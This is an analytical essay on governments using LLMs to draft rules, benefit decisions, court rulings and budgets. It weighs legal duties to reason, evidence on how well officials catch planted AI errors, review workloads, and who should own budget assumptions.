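Kerr's argument about letters was the stronger one, at least as a matter of fairness. If the director signs an unread AI letter awarding Eastside its $2 million, and Eastside hires a builder, the city should not be able to back out of the award by proving that she never thought about it. Millbank, which lost, should still be able to object to the award on that ground. Both can be true if the duty to reason is owed to the people affected by a decision, and the government cannot use its own breach of that duty as a defense.

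### Two plans for drafting rules

The US government has produced two plans that test these ideas. In the summer of 2025, the Washington Post obtained slides from DOGE, the cost-cutting team that President Trump set up that January. The slides proposed using an AI tool to help repeal half of all federal regulations by January 2026, saving 93% of the staff hours. A person would have 12 minutes to review each AI-generated proposal, and lawyers would spend 30 minutes on each proposed and final rule. Public comments would get a hundredth of a second each, or 100 seconds for 10,000 comments.

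The second plan, which ProPublica reported in January 2026, is the Transportation Department's. Officials thought Google's Gemini could do "80% to 90%" of the work of writing regulations, according to *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026). The department's general counsel told staff that getting a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that the rules needed only to be "good enough." *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) connects both plans to the administration's attempt to change a great many regulations while cutting the workforce that writes them.

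Much less is known about what followed. The DOGE slides claimed that the housing department had already used the tool to decide on more than 1,000 sections of its rules in under two weeks. The White House was noncommittal about the wider plan. In November 2025, the head of the federal personnel office told Reuters that DOGE no longer existed as a central body. After the Transportation Department news, Ascher and Lewis wrote that the plan's fate was unknown and that the many repeals expected had not reached the White House office that reviews rules. ProPublica reported that the Transportation Department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was still unpublished at the time.

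The DOGE plan would fail nearly any version of the duty to reason. Twelve minutes is not enough to learn why a rule exists, let alone what repealing it would do. The target of repealing half the rules would be a problem even with a perfect tool and unlimited time. *State Farm* requires an agency to give reasons for repealing a particular rule, but the plan sets the total before anyone has considered any of them, so staff would be looking for reasons to meet the target.

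The Transportation Department's plan is harder to judge, because the 20 minutes covers drafting but not checking. If safety engineers have already chosen a braking standard and the reasons for it, and Gemini turns their notes into a preamble, the department has done its reasoning. If Gemini proposes the standard and the engineers tidy up the text, it probably has not. Reports of the plan also include an official's remark that preambles are mostly "word salad," which Dooling quotes with some disgust. She thinks the preamble is where an agency finds out whether its reasons work, while the official apparently saw it as presentation.

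The official had a point. Jones and Ünel, of a policy institute at New York University's law school, observe that agencies largely finish a rule before taking comments, and then write their responses to protect it in court. If an LLM drafts those responses, less thinking is lost than Dooling's account of rulemaking implies.

Perhaps no agency will ever work the way the slides proposed. Ascher and Lewis say their rubber-stamping scenario may be unrealistic. They cite DOGE's former general counsel, who wrote that agencies still need lawyers and policy experts to do substantial work after the AI tools have run. The EPA plans to use AI to sort public comments but says that people will supervise throughout.

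### Which replies survive

The most obvious reply to Dooling is that staff have always drafted for their superiors. When EPA Administrator William Ruckelshaus decided in 1972 whether to ban the pesticide DDT, he used a staff summary of a 9,200-page hearing record (Environmental Law Reporter, 1974). Agencies already hire contractors to read and summarize comments. Courts have treated private consultants as the equivalent of staff for some purposes, which makes it harder to dismiss an AI system as an outsider. The legal scholar Adam Samaha has argued that rubber-stamping can be a sensible way for overworked people to reach decent decisions with a tolerable amount of effort.

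This reply defeats any demand that the signer write the text or read the whole file. *Morgan* never required that, and Dooling doesn't either. The reply is weaker against the narrower claim that someone in the agency must have reasoned. When staff draft, an employee has usually made the choices, so the agency can be said to have reasoned through her, but an LLM may produce a draft without any employee having made those choices.

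Pasquale tries to distinguish clerks further from generative AI by arguing that a clerk reasons about a world she has experienced, whereas the AI only predicts the next word. This argument is weak because it relies on a disputed account of what the models do and gets harder to defend as they improve. His better argument is that if the law requires the minister to consider the matter himself, the quality of the helper is irrelevant, and even a brilliant clerk could not consider it for him.

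The most important reply in practice comes from Jones and Ünel, who argue that courts judge the rule and not who typed it. If the evidence supports a rule and the agency has explained it coherently and answered the significant comments, they think a court is unlikely to ask how the agency used AI unless something outside the rule raises suspicion. Given the 1941 ruling, this prediction is probably right, but it only concerns whether an official would be caught. An official who never considered the evidence in a case like *Morgan* has breached her duty whether or not the other side can prove it.

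People can also be harmed when courts defer to reasoning that nobody did. Pasquale describes a Nevada plan for an AI tool to draft rulings on unemployment appeals, which would cut the work from three hours to five minutes, with a human referee signing each ruling. Experts quoted in press reports warned that a court cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's. If the referee signs without reviewing the draft, a claimant could lose her benefits and then lose in court without any person having weighed the evidence.

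Outside evidence sometimes surfaces. Courts will look into officials' thinking when there is strong evidence of bad faith, and in 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census, calling it contrived. Lawsuits can also reveal how staff used AI, as one over canceled humanities grants did. Slides that budget 12 minutes per repeal would likewise be useful evidence for a challenger.

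The last reply, that people can reason by editing, weakens Dooling's fourth step the most. Ruckelshaus also started from documents other people had written. He had a hearing examiner's decision in favor of keeping DDT in use and his staff's summary of the record. He heard oral argument, reversed the examiner and issued a 50-page opinion canceling the remaining uses. To make officials more likely to judge independently of the draft they are given, Jones and Ünel suggest having the AI propose three standards, with the case for and against each, so that officials have options to choose between.

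But Ruckelshaus heard oral argument, had three legal colleagues to help him and had a reason to take the case personally. Editing can be reasoning when the editor has enough time and material to reach a different answer, and experiments on reviewers suggest that people with less of both easily go along with a draft. The director could let an LLM write every sentence of the drainage report and still meet the duty if she had asked what happens at 7%, found out why Millbank stopped phoning and been willing to send the money to Millbank.

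## How well do officials catch errors in AI drafts?

Experiments suggest that people miss many of an AI's mistakes. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily, explains only part of this. Officials also reject a lot of correct advice, because they often can't tell it from incorrect advice.

### Evidence from before LLM drafts

In some of the first experiments on public decisions, conducted in the Netherlands and published in 2023, participants saw a prediction of teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence in front of them. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. This is only mildly reassuring, because people who defer equally to algorithms and experts can still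 follow bad advice from either.

A second Dutch experiment found selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits what one already believes. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Again, it made no significant difference whether the advice came from a machine or a person. A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, did not find selective adherence. The researchers thought this might be because a national scandal over discriminatory checks on childcare benefits had just made Dutch officials wary of such predictions.

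Police officers in the Netherlands behaved similarly when researchers gave them a realistic mock system for predicting crime. According to *‘Just like I thought’*, the officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own intuition, and explaining the recommendations did not change their trust. Relying on intuition could therefore help officers with good instincts correct a faulty system, but it could also let prejudice persist even if the system were fair. In the drainage example, a director who already believes that Eastside floods worst will probably read a draft recommending Eastside less closely than one recommending Millbank.

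In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the appearance of oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt tools that deserved more scrutiny. He also cited evidence that seeing a defendant's risk score can lead judges to give risk more weight relative to other factors. The score can therefore affect a judge's decision even when she doesn't follow it.

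Green wrote mainly about scores and predictions, which give a reviewer little to inspect. A written draft contains facts and reasons, which give the reviewer more to check but also more to be persuaded by. Green also says that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (quoted by Hindi, 2025, in *Green*), which applies to drafts too.

### Caseworkers and planted errors

The closest evidence on LLMs comes from a randomized trial with planted errors. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits that help people apply for benefits. Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's food-stamp rules. A control group of 31 saw only the questions, while the other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggested answer to each one. The researchers fixed the suggestions in advance so that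 between 53% and 100% were right, depending on the group. The results therefore don't depend on how good any particular model was in 2025.

The suggestions helped overall. Caseworkers scored 49% without them and 70% with them, and even the group with the least accurate chatbots gained 8 percentage points. But caseworkers did badly when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers compared answers on the 35 questions for which at least some caseworkers had seen a wrong suggestion.

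| Difficulty of question | Correct answers with no suggestion | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |
| All 35 questions | 38% | 73% | 19% |

A wrong suggestion halved the share of correct answers. The easy questions show the effect more clearly, because many caseworkers would have got the hard ones wrong anyway. Three-quarters of the control group answered the easy questions correctly, compared with fewer than a third of the caseworkers who saw a wrong suggestion.

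The caseworkers also rejected good advice. With a chatbot that was right every time, they answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly. They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and their agreement with accurate and inaccurate chatbots did not differ significantly. The correlation between a chatbot's accuracy and the caseworkers' estimates of it was 0.04, or almost zero. Years of experience helped only a little.

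These results weaken the case for human review purely as a way to catch mistakes. Caseworkers whose chatbots were 96% to 100% accurate averaged 76% accuracy, so their review made the answers worse. If models keep improving, the argument for letting the AI's answer stand will get stronger for questions that have a right answer. That argument doesn't apply to choosing a 3% or a 7% discount rate for the drainage report, because that choice has no right answer.

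The trial probably understates what a careful official could do. The researchers asked participants not to look anything up, and the typical question took 37 seconds. These caseworkers also cover a dozen or more programs, whereas government eligibility staff specialize more and have more training on food stamps. About 37% of the participants failed a difficult attention check, though the researchers reasonably kept them in the main results because real caseworkers are distracted too. Relative to the task, however, 37 seconds for one question is not obviously less time than the 12 minutes that DOGE's slides allowed for reviewing the repeal of a regulation.

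Gosciak and colleagues suggest giving caseworkers exact quotations from the policy manual so they can check an answer against its source. This works only if caseworkers have the time and motivation to check. The researchers are less hopeful about general warnings that the AI makes mistakes, because such warnings have had little success and may make people distrust correct answers.

*The Decision to Verify* (2026) provides more indirect evidence, from an experiment on people who used a chatbot to search for information. Participants who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot's answer was right and worse when it was wrong. An agency that trains its staff to be skeptical should therefore expect them to reject some correct answers along with the wrong ones, unless it also teaches them how to check.

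### Does a draft change the reviewer's own view?

A draft could also influence a reviewer's opinion even if she spots every false statement in it. One form of this is anchoring, the tendency of people's judgments to move toward the first number they see. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes a 2006 experiment in which legal professionals rolled two dice before choosing a sentence, and their sentences moved toward the number they had rolled. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and AI, lists several other experiments that found anchoring in judges or jurors, as well as experiments that found confirmation bias, the habit of favoring evidence for what one already thinks.

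The dice experiment shows that even an irrelevant number can sway an expert. The figure in a competent AI draft usually reflects something about the case, so moving toward it may be sensible, but the reviewer can't tell afterward how far it moved her. Suppose an inspector would have fined a landlord $3,000, but the draft proposes $8,000 and she signs at $6,000. She may well remember that she lowered the proposed fine, without realizing that the draft led her to double her own. Posner made a similar point about editors, who he said do not realize how much the first draft controls.

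One remedy is to have officials decide before they see the draft. Gosciak and colleagues didn't test this, but their control group answered without suggestions, which gives some idea of the possible effect. On the easy questions, about 75% of caseworkers would have written down the right answer first. A wrong suggestion would then have conflicted with their own answer, giving them a good reason to check the rulebook. On the hard questions, 78% would have written down a wrong answer, so most of the conflicts would have been with correct suggestions. Deciding first therefore looks most useful where officials know the subject well. It could also backfire if officials who have already written down a decision read the draft mainly for confirmation, as the Dutch police results suggest they might.

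The method takes little time if the official only has to record the main choices. Before opening the drainage report, the director could write down a discount rate, which neighborhood she leans toward and what would change her mind, which might take ten minutes. If she later signed a report that differed from her notes, she would at least know she had changed her mind and could ask herself why.

### What trials in working offices measured

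Government trials generally measure time saved more carefully than errors missed. In one comparison from the field experiment *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025), staff with AI produced work of 17% higher quality and finished 34% faster than a control group. In a survey reported in Global Government Forum's *GenAI on the rise* (2025), more than 40% of UK public servants in finance, transformation and digital jobs said they had come across errors that generative AI caused in their work. The survey gives a rough idea of how common errors are, but it covers only those that somebody noticed.

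The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, piloted two AI tools for asylum decisions in 2024 and tried to measure their effects on both time and quality (*Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process*, 2025). One tool summarizes transcripts of asylum interviews, which can run to 50 pages or more. The other searches and summarizes the ministry's information about the countries asylum seekers fled. In the summary pilot, decision-makers logged 334 cases with the tool, and a comparison group logged 95 without it. Those with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster. The search tool saved an average of 37 minutes per case.

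The Home Office also checked a sample of decisions from each group, found similar quality, and concluded that the summaries had neither helped nor harmed. This is weak evidence about whether decision-makers catch errors, because they never saw most of the known ones. Technical specialists had read every summary beforehand and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or left something out. The 23 minutes does not include the specialists' time. The 9% figure comes from 2024, and a current model would probably do better, but the pilot does not show what a caseworker would do with the bad summaries that remained.

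In the interviews that followed, no one thought the summaries had influenced their decisions. This is weak evidence, because people are poor at noticing when something has anchored them. The legal professionals who rolled dice would presumably also have denied that the dice influenced them.

When asked in Parliament for the tools' error rates in April 2026, a minister repeated the 9% figure in a written answer, *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), and added that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries they received. The 23% measures confidence, not errors, and comes from a survey with 26 responses, so it represents about six people. Norris also said that the ministry had not yet put the summary tool into operational use.

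The ministry's main safeguard is that decision-makers cannot use the tool by itself to decide a claim. A legal opinion for the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, disputes how effective this is. According to EIN, its central point is that both tools "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider" and so filter the evidence. If a summary leaves out the one sentence in which an applicant explained why she fled, nothing on the page will look wrong. A caseworker could find the omission by reading the full transcript closely, but that would use up much of the 23 minutes saved.

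The asylum applicant would be the person most likely to notice an error, since she was at the interview. But the Home Office does not tell applicants when it uses AI tools in their cases, according to SOAS's *The use of AI in the UK asylum system*.

In American courts, outside readers have caught errors that the judges who signed the rulings missed. Federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey had to withdraw rulings after litigants pointed out invented quotations, nonexistent allegations and misstated case outcomes, according to the R Street Institute. Two judges later acknowledged that their staff had used AI to help draft orders that contained errors, PYMNTS reported. Litigants have a strong reason to read every line of a ruling, but few people read the assumptions in a city budget that closely.

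A much larger trial, with 1,559 Pakistani trial judges, found gains but had to rely on outside readers to detect mistakes. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,197 judges to receive an AI assistant called JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, 180 to receive the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and 182 to take only the general course. The researchers could measure finished cases only by district, so they compared districts with more and fewer trained judges. At the median level of exposure to trained judges, a district resolved about 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%, and the rate of appeals fell slightly.

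The appeal rate is some evidence that the faster work wasn't worse, but a losing party appeals only if she thinks something went wrong and can afford to. Mehmood and colleagues also had GPT compare judges' written opinions from before and after the experiment, and found a slight improvement. Two experienced Pakistani lawyers agreed with GPT's preferences about 71% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other. That supports using GPT to assess legal writing, but a well-written opinion can still misstate what a witness said.

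The training result may be the most useful finding for other governments. Judges who learned to use JudgeGPT in their own work used it about four times as much as those who took the general course. They also shifted toward improving and summarizing text and away from open-ended legal questions, where wrong answers take longer to detect. Steering people toward tasks they can check may be easier than teaching them to check better.

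### Three times as many drafts

Better models should reduce the number of faulty documents that an office issues, but this also depends on how many drafts the office produces and how carefully people read them. If an office produces $N$ drafts, a share $e$ of them are faulty and reviewers catch a share $c$ of the faults, then the number of faulty documents that go out is

$$F = N \times e \times (1-c).$$

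A hypothetical benefits office issues 1,000 AI-drafted letters a month, 5% of which are faulty. Its reviewers spend 10 minutes on each letter and catch 60% of the faults. The office then buys a model with a 1% fault rate and triples its output without hiring anyone. Reviewers now have 3 minutes and 20 seconds per letter and catch 30% of the faults.

| | Old model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Letters drafted | 1,000 | 3,000 |
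| Faulty drafts | 50 | 30 |
| Faults caught | 30 | 9 |
| Faulty letters issued | 20 | 21 |
| Total review time | 167 hours | 167 hours |
| Review time per fault caught | 5.6 hours | 18.5 hours |

The model is five times as reliable, but the office sends out one more faulty letter than before. The catch rates are made up, but 30% isn't especially pessimistic, since fewer than a fifth of answers in the caseworker trial were right when the suggestion was wrong. Hurry may not be the only reason reviewers catch a smaller share of errors, because a reviewer who has opened 99 sound letters has little reason to expect a problem in the hundredth.

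Whether the office is doing worse depends on why it tripled its output. Each recipient's chance of getting a faulty letter has fallen from 2% to 0.7%. If the extra 2,000 letters went to people who had waited months for an answer, most of them would gladly accept that risk. The office has gained little, however, if it is now writing letters that nobody needed.

A manager might want to stop reviewing because of the time it takes. To get back to catching 60%, the office would have to spend 10 minutes on each of the 3,000 letters, or 500 hours a month. The additional 333 hours would stop nine more faulty letters, at 37 hours each. That could be worth it for a letter that wrongly cuts off a family's income, but it plainly isn't for one that gives the wrong office hours.

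In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, told a conference that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" after cuts to staff and contract support. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, reports that he wants AI tools to "do the work, and then report back to us." Rojas was talking about AI agents, which carry out tasks on computer systems, not about drafted decisions. He would let them run without a person only with minimal privileges, continuous monitoring and a good framework for managing risk. His argument about cuts also applies to drafts, but his safeguards transfer less well, because software that can detect an agent entering a part of the network it should not be in would find it harder to detect that a letter treats someone unfairly.

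More staff would not help much if they had no real power over the tool. The Roosevelt Institute warns that giving government workers limited control over new technologies leads to new kinds of errors and heavier workloads. The workers may also be blamed. Green worries that oversight policies shift responsibility for an algorithm's failures onto frontline staff who did not choose it and have little power to change it. In the invented office, the clerk who has 3 minutes and 20 seconds per letter signed all 21 faulty ones, while the manager who tripled the output can truthfully say that a person reviewed every letter. Blaming the clerk would be unfair even if the courts accepted her signature as valid.

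Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, disagreed with Rojas at the same conference and favored keeping humans in the loop. Speaking about security, he compared deploying AI to handing a child a gun, after which "you are still responsible for the consequences." By that comparison, the manager who deploys AI in the benefits office is responsible for the letters, whether or not a clerk signs them.

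Green proposes moving much of the oversight from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the human review it promises works, and the public would have a chance to examine and approve the plan. The benefits office could get some of that evidence by inserting known errors into a few dozen drafts and counting how many its reviewers found. If they found 30%, the manager could slow the work down, or have them review only the letters that could do serious harm and take responsibility for the rest himself.

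## Who should choose the assumptions in an AI-drafted budget?

A finance office builds a budget by adjusting last year's revenue and spending for assumptions such as growth and inflation. Small changes in these assumptions have large effects. If the city in the drainage example collects $500 million a year, raising its assumed revenue growth by one percentage point adds $5 million to projected revenue.

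| Assumption | What it applies to | Small change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue growth | $500 million in taxes and fees | 3% instead of 2% | $5 million more revenue |
| Tax yield | $250 million in property tax bills | Residents pay 98% instead of 97% | $2.5 million more revenue |
| Caseload | 4,000 households in emergency housing, at $15,000 each | 5% fewer households | $3 million less spending |
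| Pay | $300 million in wages | A 2% raise instead of 3% | $3 million less spending |
| Inflation | $100 million in purchases | 2% instead of 3% | $1 million less spending |
| Discount rate | A $100 million pension bill due in 20 years | 7% instead of 6% | $5.3 million less to set aside today |

The first five changes make the city look about $14.5 million better off in the first year, and a reviewer would struggle to object to any one of them.

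The revenue growth assumption matters most because growth compounds. If the city's spending rises 2.5% a year, the choice between assuming 2% and 3% revenue growth determines whether the budget balances.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue at 3% growth | 515.0 | 530.5 | 546.4 | 1,591.8 |
| Revenue at 2% growth | 510.0 | 520.2 | 530.6 | 1,560.8 |
| Difference | 5.0 | 10.3 | 15.8 | 31.0 |
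| Balance at 3% growth | +2.5 | +5.1 | +7.9 | +15.6 |
| Balance at 2% growth | −2.5 | −5.1 | −7.8 | −15.5 |

With the same services and tax rates, the city has either a $7.9 million surplus or a $7.8 million deficit in year three. Most American cities must balance their budgets, so under the 2% assumption the council would have to cut spending or raise taxes.

### Figures that nobody chose

If a staff member leaves the revenue growth cell of a spreadsheet empty, projected revenue stays flat and somebody will probably notice. An LLM asked to draft next year's budget from last year's is more likely to fill the gap with a plausible number. It might keep last year's 3% growth, take the pay raise from an expired union contract and use 2% for inflation because many central banks aim for that. To a reader, the budget would look finished and its numbers sensible.

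Lee Spell, who manages the city of Kingsland, Georgia, wanted rules for data centers and found regulations that DeKalb County had proposed. He used ChatGPT to turn them into an ordinance, according to Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026). Any limits that survived the rewriting would have been drawn up for DeKalb.

People also leave old figures in budgets. An Oklahoma school district came up nearly half a million dollars short after administrators failed to update its budget (Pfeifer, *Miscalculation leaves rural Oklahoma school district scrambling to close budget gap*, 2026). DeKalb's school district spent years working from the wrong share of a sales tax and now has to delay some school improvements (WSB-TV, *DeKalb County School Board faces budget woes after tax miscalculation*, 2026). Neither report mentions AI. An LLM that compared every figure with its source might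 have caught both mistakes.

Nobody seems to have documented a public budget that went wrong because of an assumption an AI supplied. The closest case is a $435,000 report on council staffing that the consulting firm Deloitte wrote for Wellington, New Zealand. The mayor, Andrew Little, said that AI had written "large chunks" of it and that it double-counted staff and overstated expenses by $21.5 million, according to Cross (2026), in *Wellington Council's $435K Deloitte Report Had AI Writing*. Double-counting is easier to find, since anyone with the staff list can check for it. The report's fine print is more worrying, because Deloitte warned there that the assumptions needed validation and that nobody should rely on them for decisions.

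### Why a better forecast doesn't settle the figure

A forecaster estimates how likely each growth rate is. Somebody then has to choose the single rate the budget will assume, and the totals follow by arithmetic. An LLM can do the arithmetic and may forecast well, but the choice of rate depends on how bad it would be for that rate to prove too high or too low.

If the city assumes too much revenue, it has to cut services in the middle of the year, and the people who use those services pay for the error. If it assumes too little, it cuts services or raises taxes for no reason, then ends the year with money left over. Let $o$ be the harm from each dollar of revenue that the city counts on and doesn't get, and $u$ the harm from each dollar that it gets and hadn't counted on. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that revenue falls below the assumed amount $x$. Raising $x$ by a dollar does harm $o$ if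 revenue falls short, and avoids harm $u$ if it doesn't. The best assumption is where the two balance, so that $o\,F(x) = u\,(1-F(x))$, or

$$F(x) = \frac{u}{u+o}.$$

Suppose an AI forecasts revenue growth of 2.5%, with about a two-in-three chance that actual growth will be within a point of that. A council member who thinks midyear cuts are three times as harmful as unneeded ones should want a figure that growth has only a 25% chance of falling below, which is about 1.8%. A colleague with the opposite priorities should want about 3.2%. Their budgets would differ by almost $7 million in the first year, though both accept the same forecast. Even a perfectly calibrated AI wouldn't settle their disagreement, which is about whom the city should protect.

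An LLM could infer a ratio from the city's past budgets, but it would repeat the caution of earlier councils, and voters may have elected the current council to change that. National governments' caution has also changed over time. Canada underestimated its deficits in the late 1980s and early 1990s, then overestimated them from 1994 to 2004, perhaps to reduce the risk of missing its balanced-budget target (Frankel, 2011, *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*).

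This is the best argument for giving every major assumption a named human owner, and it would hold even if the AI made no errors. Legislators and auditors could also question that person. An LLM can produce a fluent answer to "why 3%?", but it did not weigh the city's interests on anyone's authority. In *AI can accelerate municipal finance. It cannot own the numbers*, an opinion piece in a municipal bond trade paper, Widigan (2026) accepts that AI can work overnight but objects that it "cannot sit at the council table." Some laws already require a human owner. In Texas, an appropriations bill generally can't take effect until the elected comptroller certifies that the state expects enough revenue to pay for it. The comptroller could use an AI estimate but would still be responsible for the certification.

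A budget's calculations can also contain choices. Tax revenue often grows faster or slower than the economy, so a budget model needs a figure for the relationship. If revenue rises by 1.2% for each 1% of economic growth, a 3% growth assumption produces 3.6% more revenue. A finance director who chose the 3% may not know that the model contains the 1.2. She therefore needs to see every input that could change the balance, including the ones that look technical, though she doesn't need to redo the multiplication.

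### What finance offices do now

National finance ministries mostly keep the choice with people, at least officially. OECD's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Public Financial Management* (2025), written for a meeting of budget officials, describes the AI models with the best forecasts as a gain in accuracy but a loss of transparency, because nobody can fully understand their assumptions. Governments have therefore concentrated on using AI to improve human modelling and to test longstanding assumptions. Sweden's financial management authority has worked on an application that shows how much each variable contributed to a model's prediction. That would help a finance director explain how the model reached an estimate, but not justify relying on it in the budget.

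Ministries have also been slow to let AI write fiscal reports. The OECD suggests this may be partly because they are unsure how automation would affect their responsibilities to auditors and the legislature. During the debates on the 2024 budget, France's finance ministry used an LLM for a narrower task, summarizing 94% of 5,400 proposed amendments in 10 minutes. The error rate was 5% to 10%, which implies about 250 to 500 faulty summaries, though a current model should do better.

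What budget specialists call prescriptive AI raises harder questions because it recommends actions, such as how to divide money between departments. OECD's *AI in Government* lists it under "untapped potential." The 2025 paper raises, but does not answer, the question of how to define accountability if algorithms make fiscal decisions. An LLM that drafts a whole budget is already close to prescriptive, even if the finance office considers it a writing tool.

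International Monetary Fund staff are more enthusiastic. In *Harnessing Emerging Digital Technologies toward a New Frontier of Public Financial Management*, Pattanayak, Rivero del Paso and colleagues (2026) imagine AI agents that validate data, produce reports and handle approvals during budget preparation, "eliminating redundant layers of review." A second check of the arithmetic may well be redundant, but a review meeting is also where somebody asks why the growth figure is so high. An agency that measures reviews by the arithmetic errors they catch could abolish the meeting without noticing that nobody asks such questions any more. Pattanayak and colleagues also observe that government forecasting still relies mostly on linear models and simple indicators, so for now a finance office is probably more likely to get an unexamined assumption from a chatbot that drafts its budget report than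 from an advanced forecasting system.

Advice for local governments is mostly about tools. ICMA, an association of city and county managers, suggests using generative AI to spot unusual transactions, compare figures with benchmarks and list where spending departed from the budget, all of which are calculations. The Government Finance Officers Association offered its members a basic-level session at its June 2025 conference, *Ready or Not*, which covered current uses, suppliers and risks.

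### The officials' own record

The argument against letting officials choose the assumptions is that they have often chosen badly, erring in a predictable direction. Frankel compared government forecasts with actual outcomes in 33 countries, most of them European.

| Average over-forecast | One year ahead | Two years ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth (percentage points) | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
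| Budget balance (% of GDP) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

Honest forecasters also make bigger errors when they look further ahead, but their errors should fall on both sides. The governments' errors were mostly too optimistic, which made painful decisions look unnecessary, and they were worse in booms. Over three years, the American and British governments overestimated their budget balances by about 3% of GDP on average, roughly the size of their actual deficits. They kept predicting that the deficit would disappear. In 2001, the White House expected surpluses of nearly $5 trillion over ten years, which helped it win support for tax cuts. The ten-year forecast soon changed to a $5 trillion deficit.

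Biased assumptions may not explain all of this, since, as Frankel notes, a government may publish the balance it is aiming for and then give in to pressure to spend more. But when growth was a percentage point below forecast, the budget balance was typically worse by about half a percent of GDP, so optimism about growth probably explains a good deal of it.

Strict budget rules seem to have made the bias worse. Countries subject to the euro area's deficit limits made more optimistic forecasts than others, and Frankel concludes that their leaders met the targets by adjusting their forecasts instead of their policies. According to *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, most euro countries that broke the limit of 3% of GDP kept forecasting, every year until the crisis of 2010, that they would soon be back under it. A finance director whose city must balance its budget faces the same temptation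 when raising an assumption from 2% to 3% turns her deficit into a surplus. Naming her as the assumption's owner doesn't remove the temptation, particularly if the mayor appointed her.

Many countries have responded by giving part of the job to people whom ministers can't easily pressure. In Chile, independent expert panels estimate the long-run trends that determine how much of a deficit is temporary. Frankel credits the panels for the lack of optimism in Chile's forecasts, even in booms, though Chile is only one case. In Britain, the Office for Budget Responsibility produces the official forecasts, while ministers decide on taxes and spending. The OECD (2024) counted 29 member countries that had independent fiscal institutions by 2021. These are public bodies that prepare or scrutinize such forecasts.

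The evidence that independent fiscal councils work has improved. *Independent Fiscal Councils* (Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues, 2018), an IMF study, found only a tentative association between the councils and more accurate forecasts. *Does oversight pay off?* (Metz, Ulloa-Suárez and Valencia, 2026) estimated their effect in 55 European and Latin American countries from 1998 to 2019, using the fact that countries created councils at different times. Errors in growth forecasts fell within two years of a council's creation. Errors in revenue and spending forecasts took four to five years to fall, which fits the idea that governments become more careful once someone has been checking them publicly for a while.

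Human officials don't need to do all the forecasting themselves, and in many countries the politicians in charge no longer do. But the fiscal bodies are still made up of people who can explain their figures to a parliament, and governments still decide how much risk to take when using those figures.

### Could an AI do the fiscal body's job?

AI forecasters are now good enough to make this a serious proposal. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares teams of AI systems with professional forecasters on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the ten professionals beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in the summer 2026 round, a statistical tie. A year earlier, the gap was 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) describes a similar result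 against people with exceptional forecasting records.

These comparisons are weaker evidence about three-year budget forecasts than they seem. The questions in Metaculus's spring round all concerned events that would be settled within about five months. Official bias is greatest three years out, but bots came close to the professionals only this year, so nobody has yet been able to check the bots' three-year forecasts against outcomes. Testing a current model on past years doesn't help much, because it may have learned the outcomes in training. A city would also have to choose which AI system to use, and the choice matters a great deal, since a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points.

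The contests also measure skill, whereas the officials' problem is mainly motive. An AI has the advantage of not having to win an election, but it can pick up optimism from what it reads. Merola and Pérez (2013), in *Fiscal forecast errors*, found that international agencies' deficit forecasts had, to some extent, the same problems as governments' own. They suggest that the agencies' staff lacked information, looked for it in official forecasts and absorbed the political bias in them. An LLM that relies on the finance ministry's documents could easily pick up the same bias.

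An official could also run the AI repeatedly and keep the forecast she prefers. Suppose its growth estimates vary from run to run with a standard deviation of half a point. If she runs it 20 times and keeps the highest estimate, she can expect a figure about 0.9 points above the average, nearly enough to turn a 2% forecast into a 3% one. She could then accurately describe the result as the AI's forecast. Making the AI's figure the default would give her a strong reason to do this, and would make the figure harder to question because it would seem to come from outside politics.

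An AI default could still be an improvement if an independent body ran the system, fixed the instructions in advance and published every run. Officials who wanted a more optimistic figure would then have to depart from the default publicly. Even so, the default should cover only the forecast, since the city would still have to choose between 1.8% and 3.2%. Also, if hundreds of cities relied on one model and it failed to predict a recession, they would all have to make midyear cuts at once.

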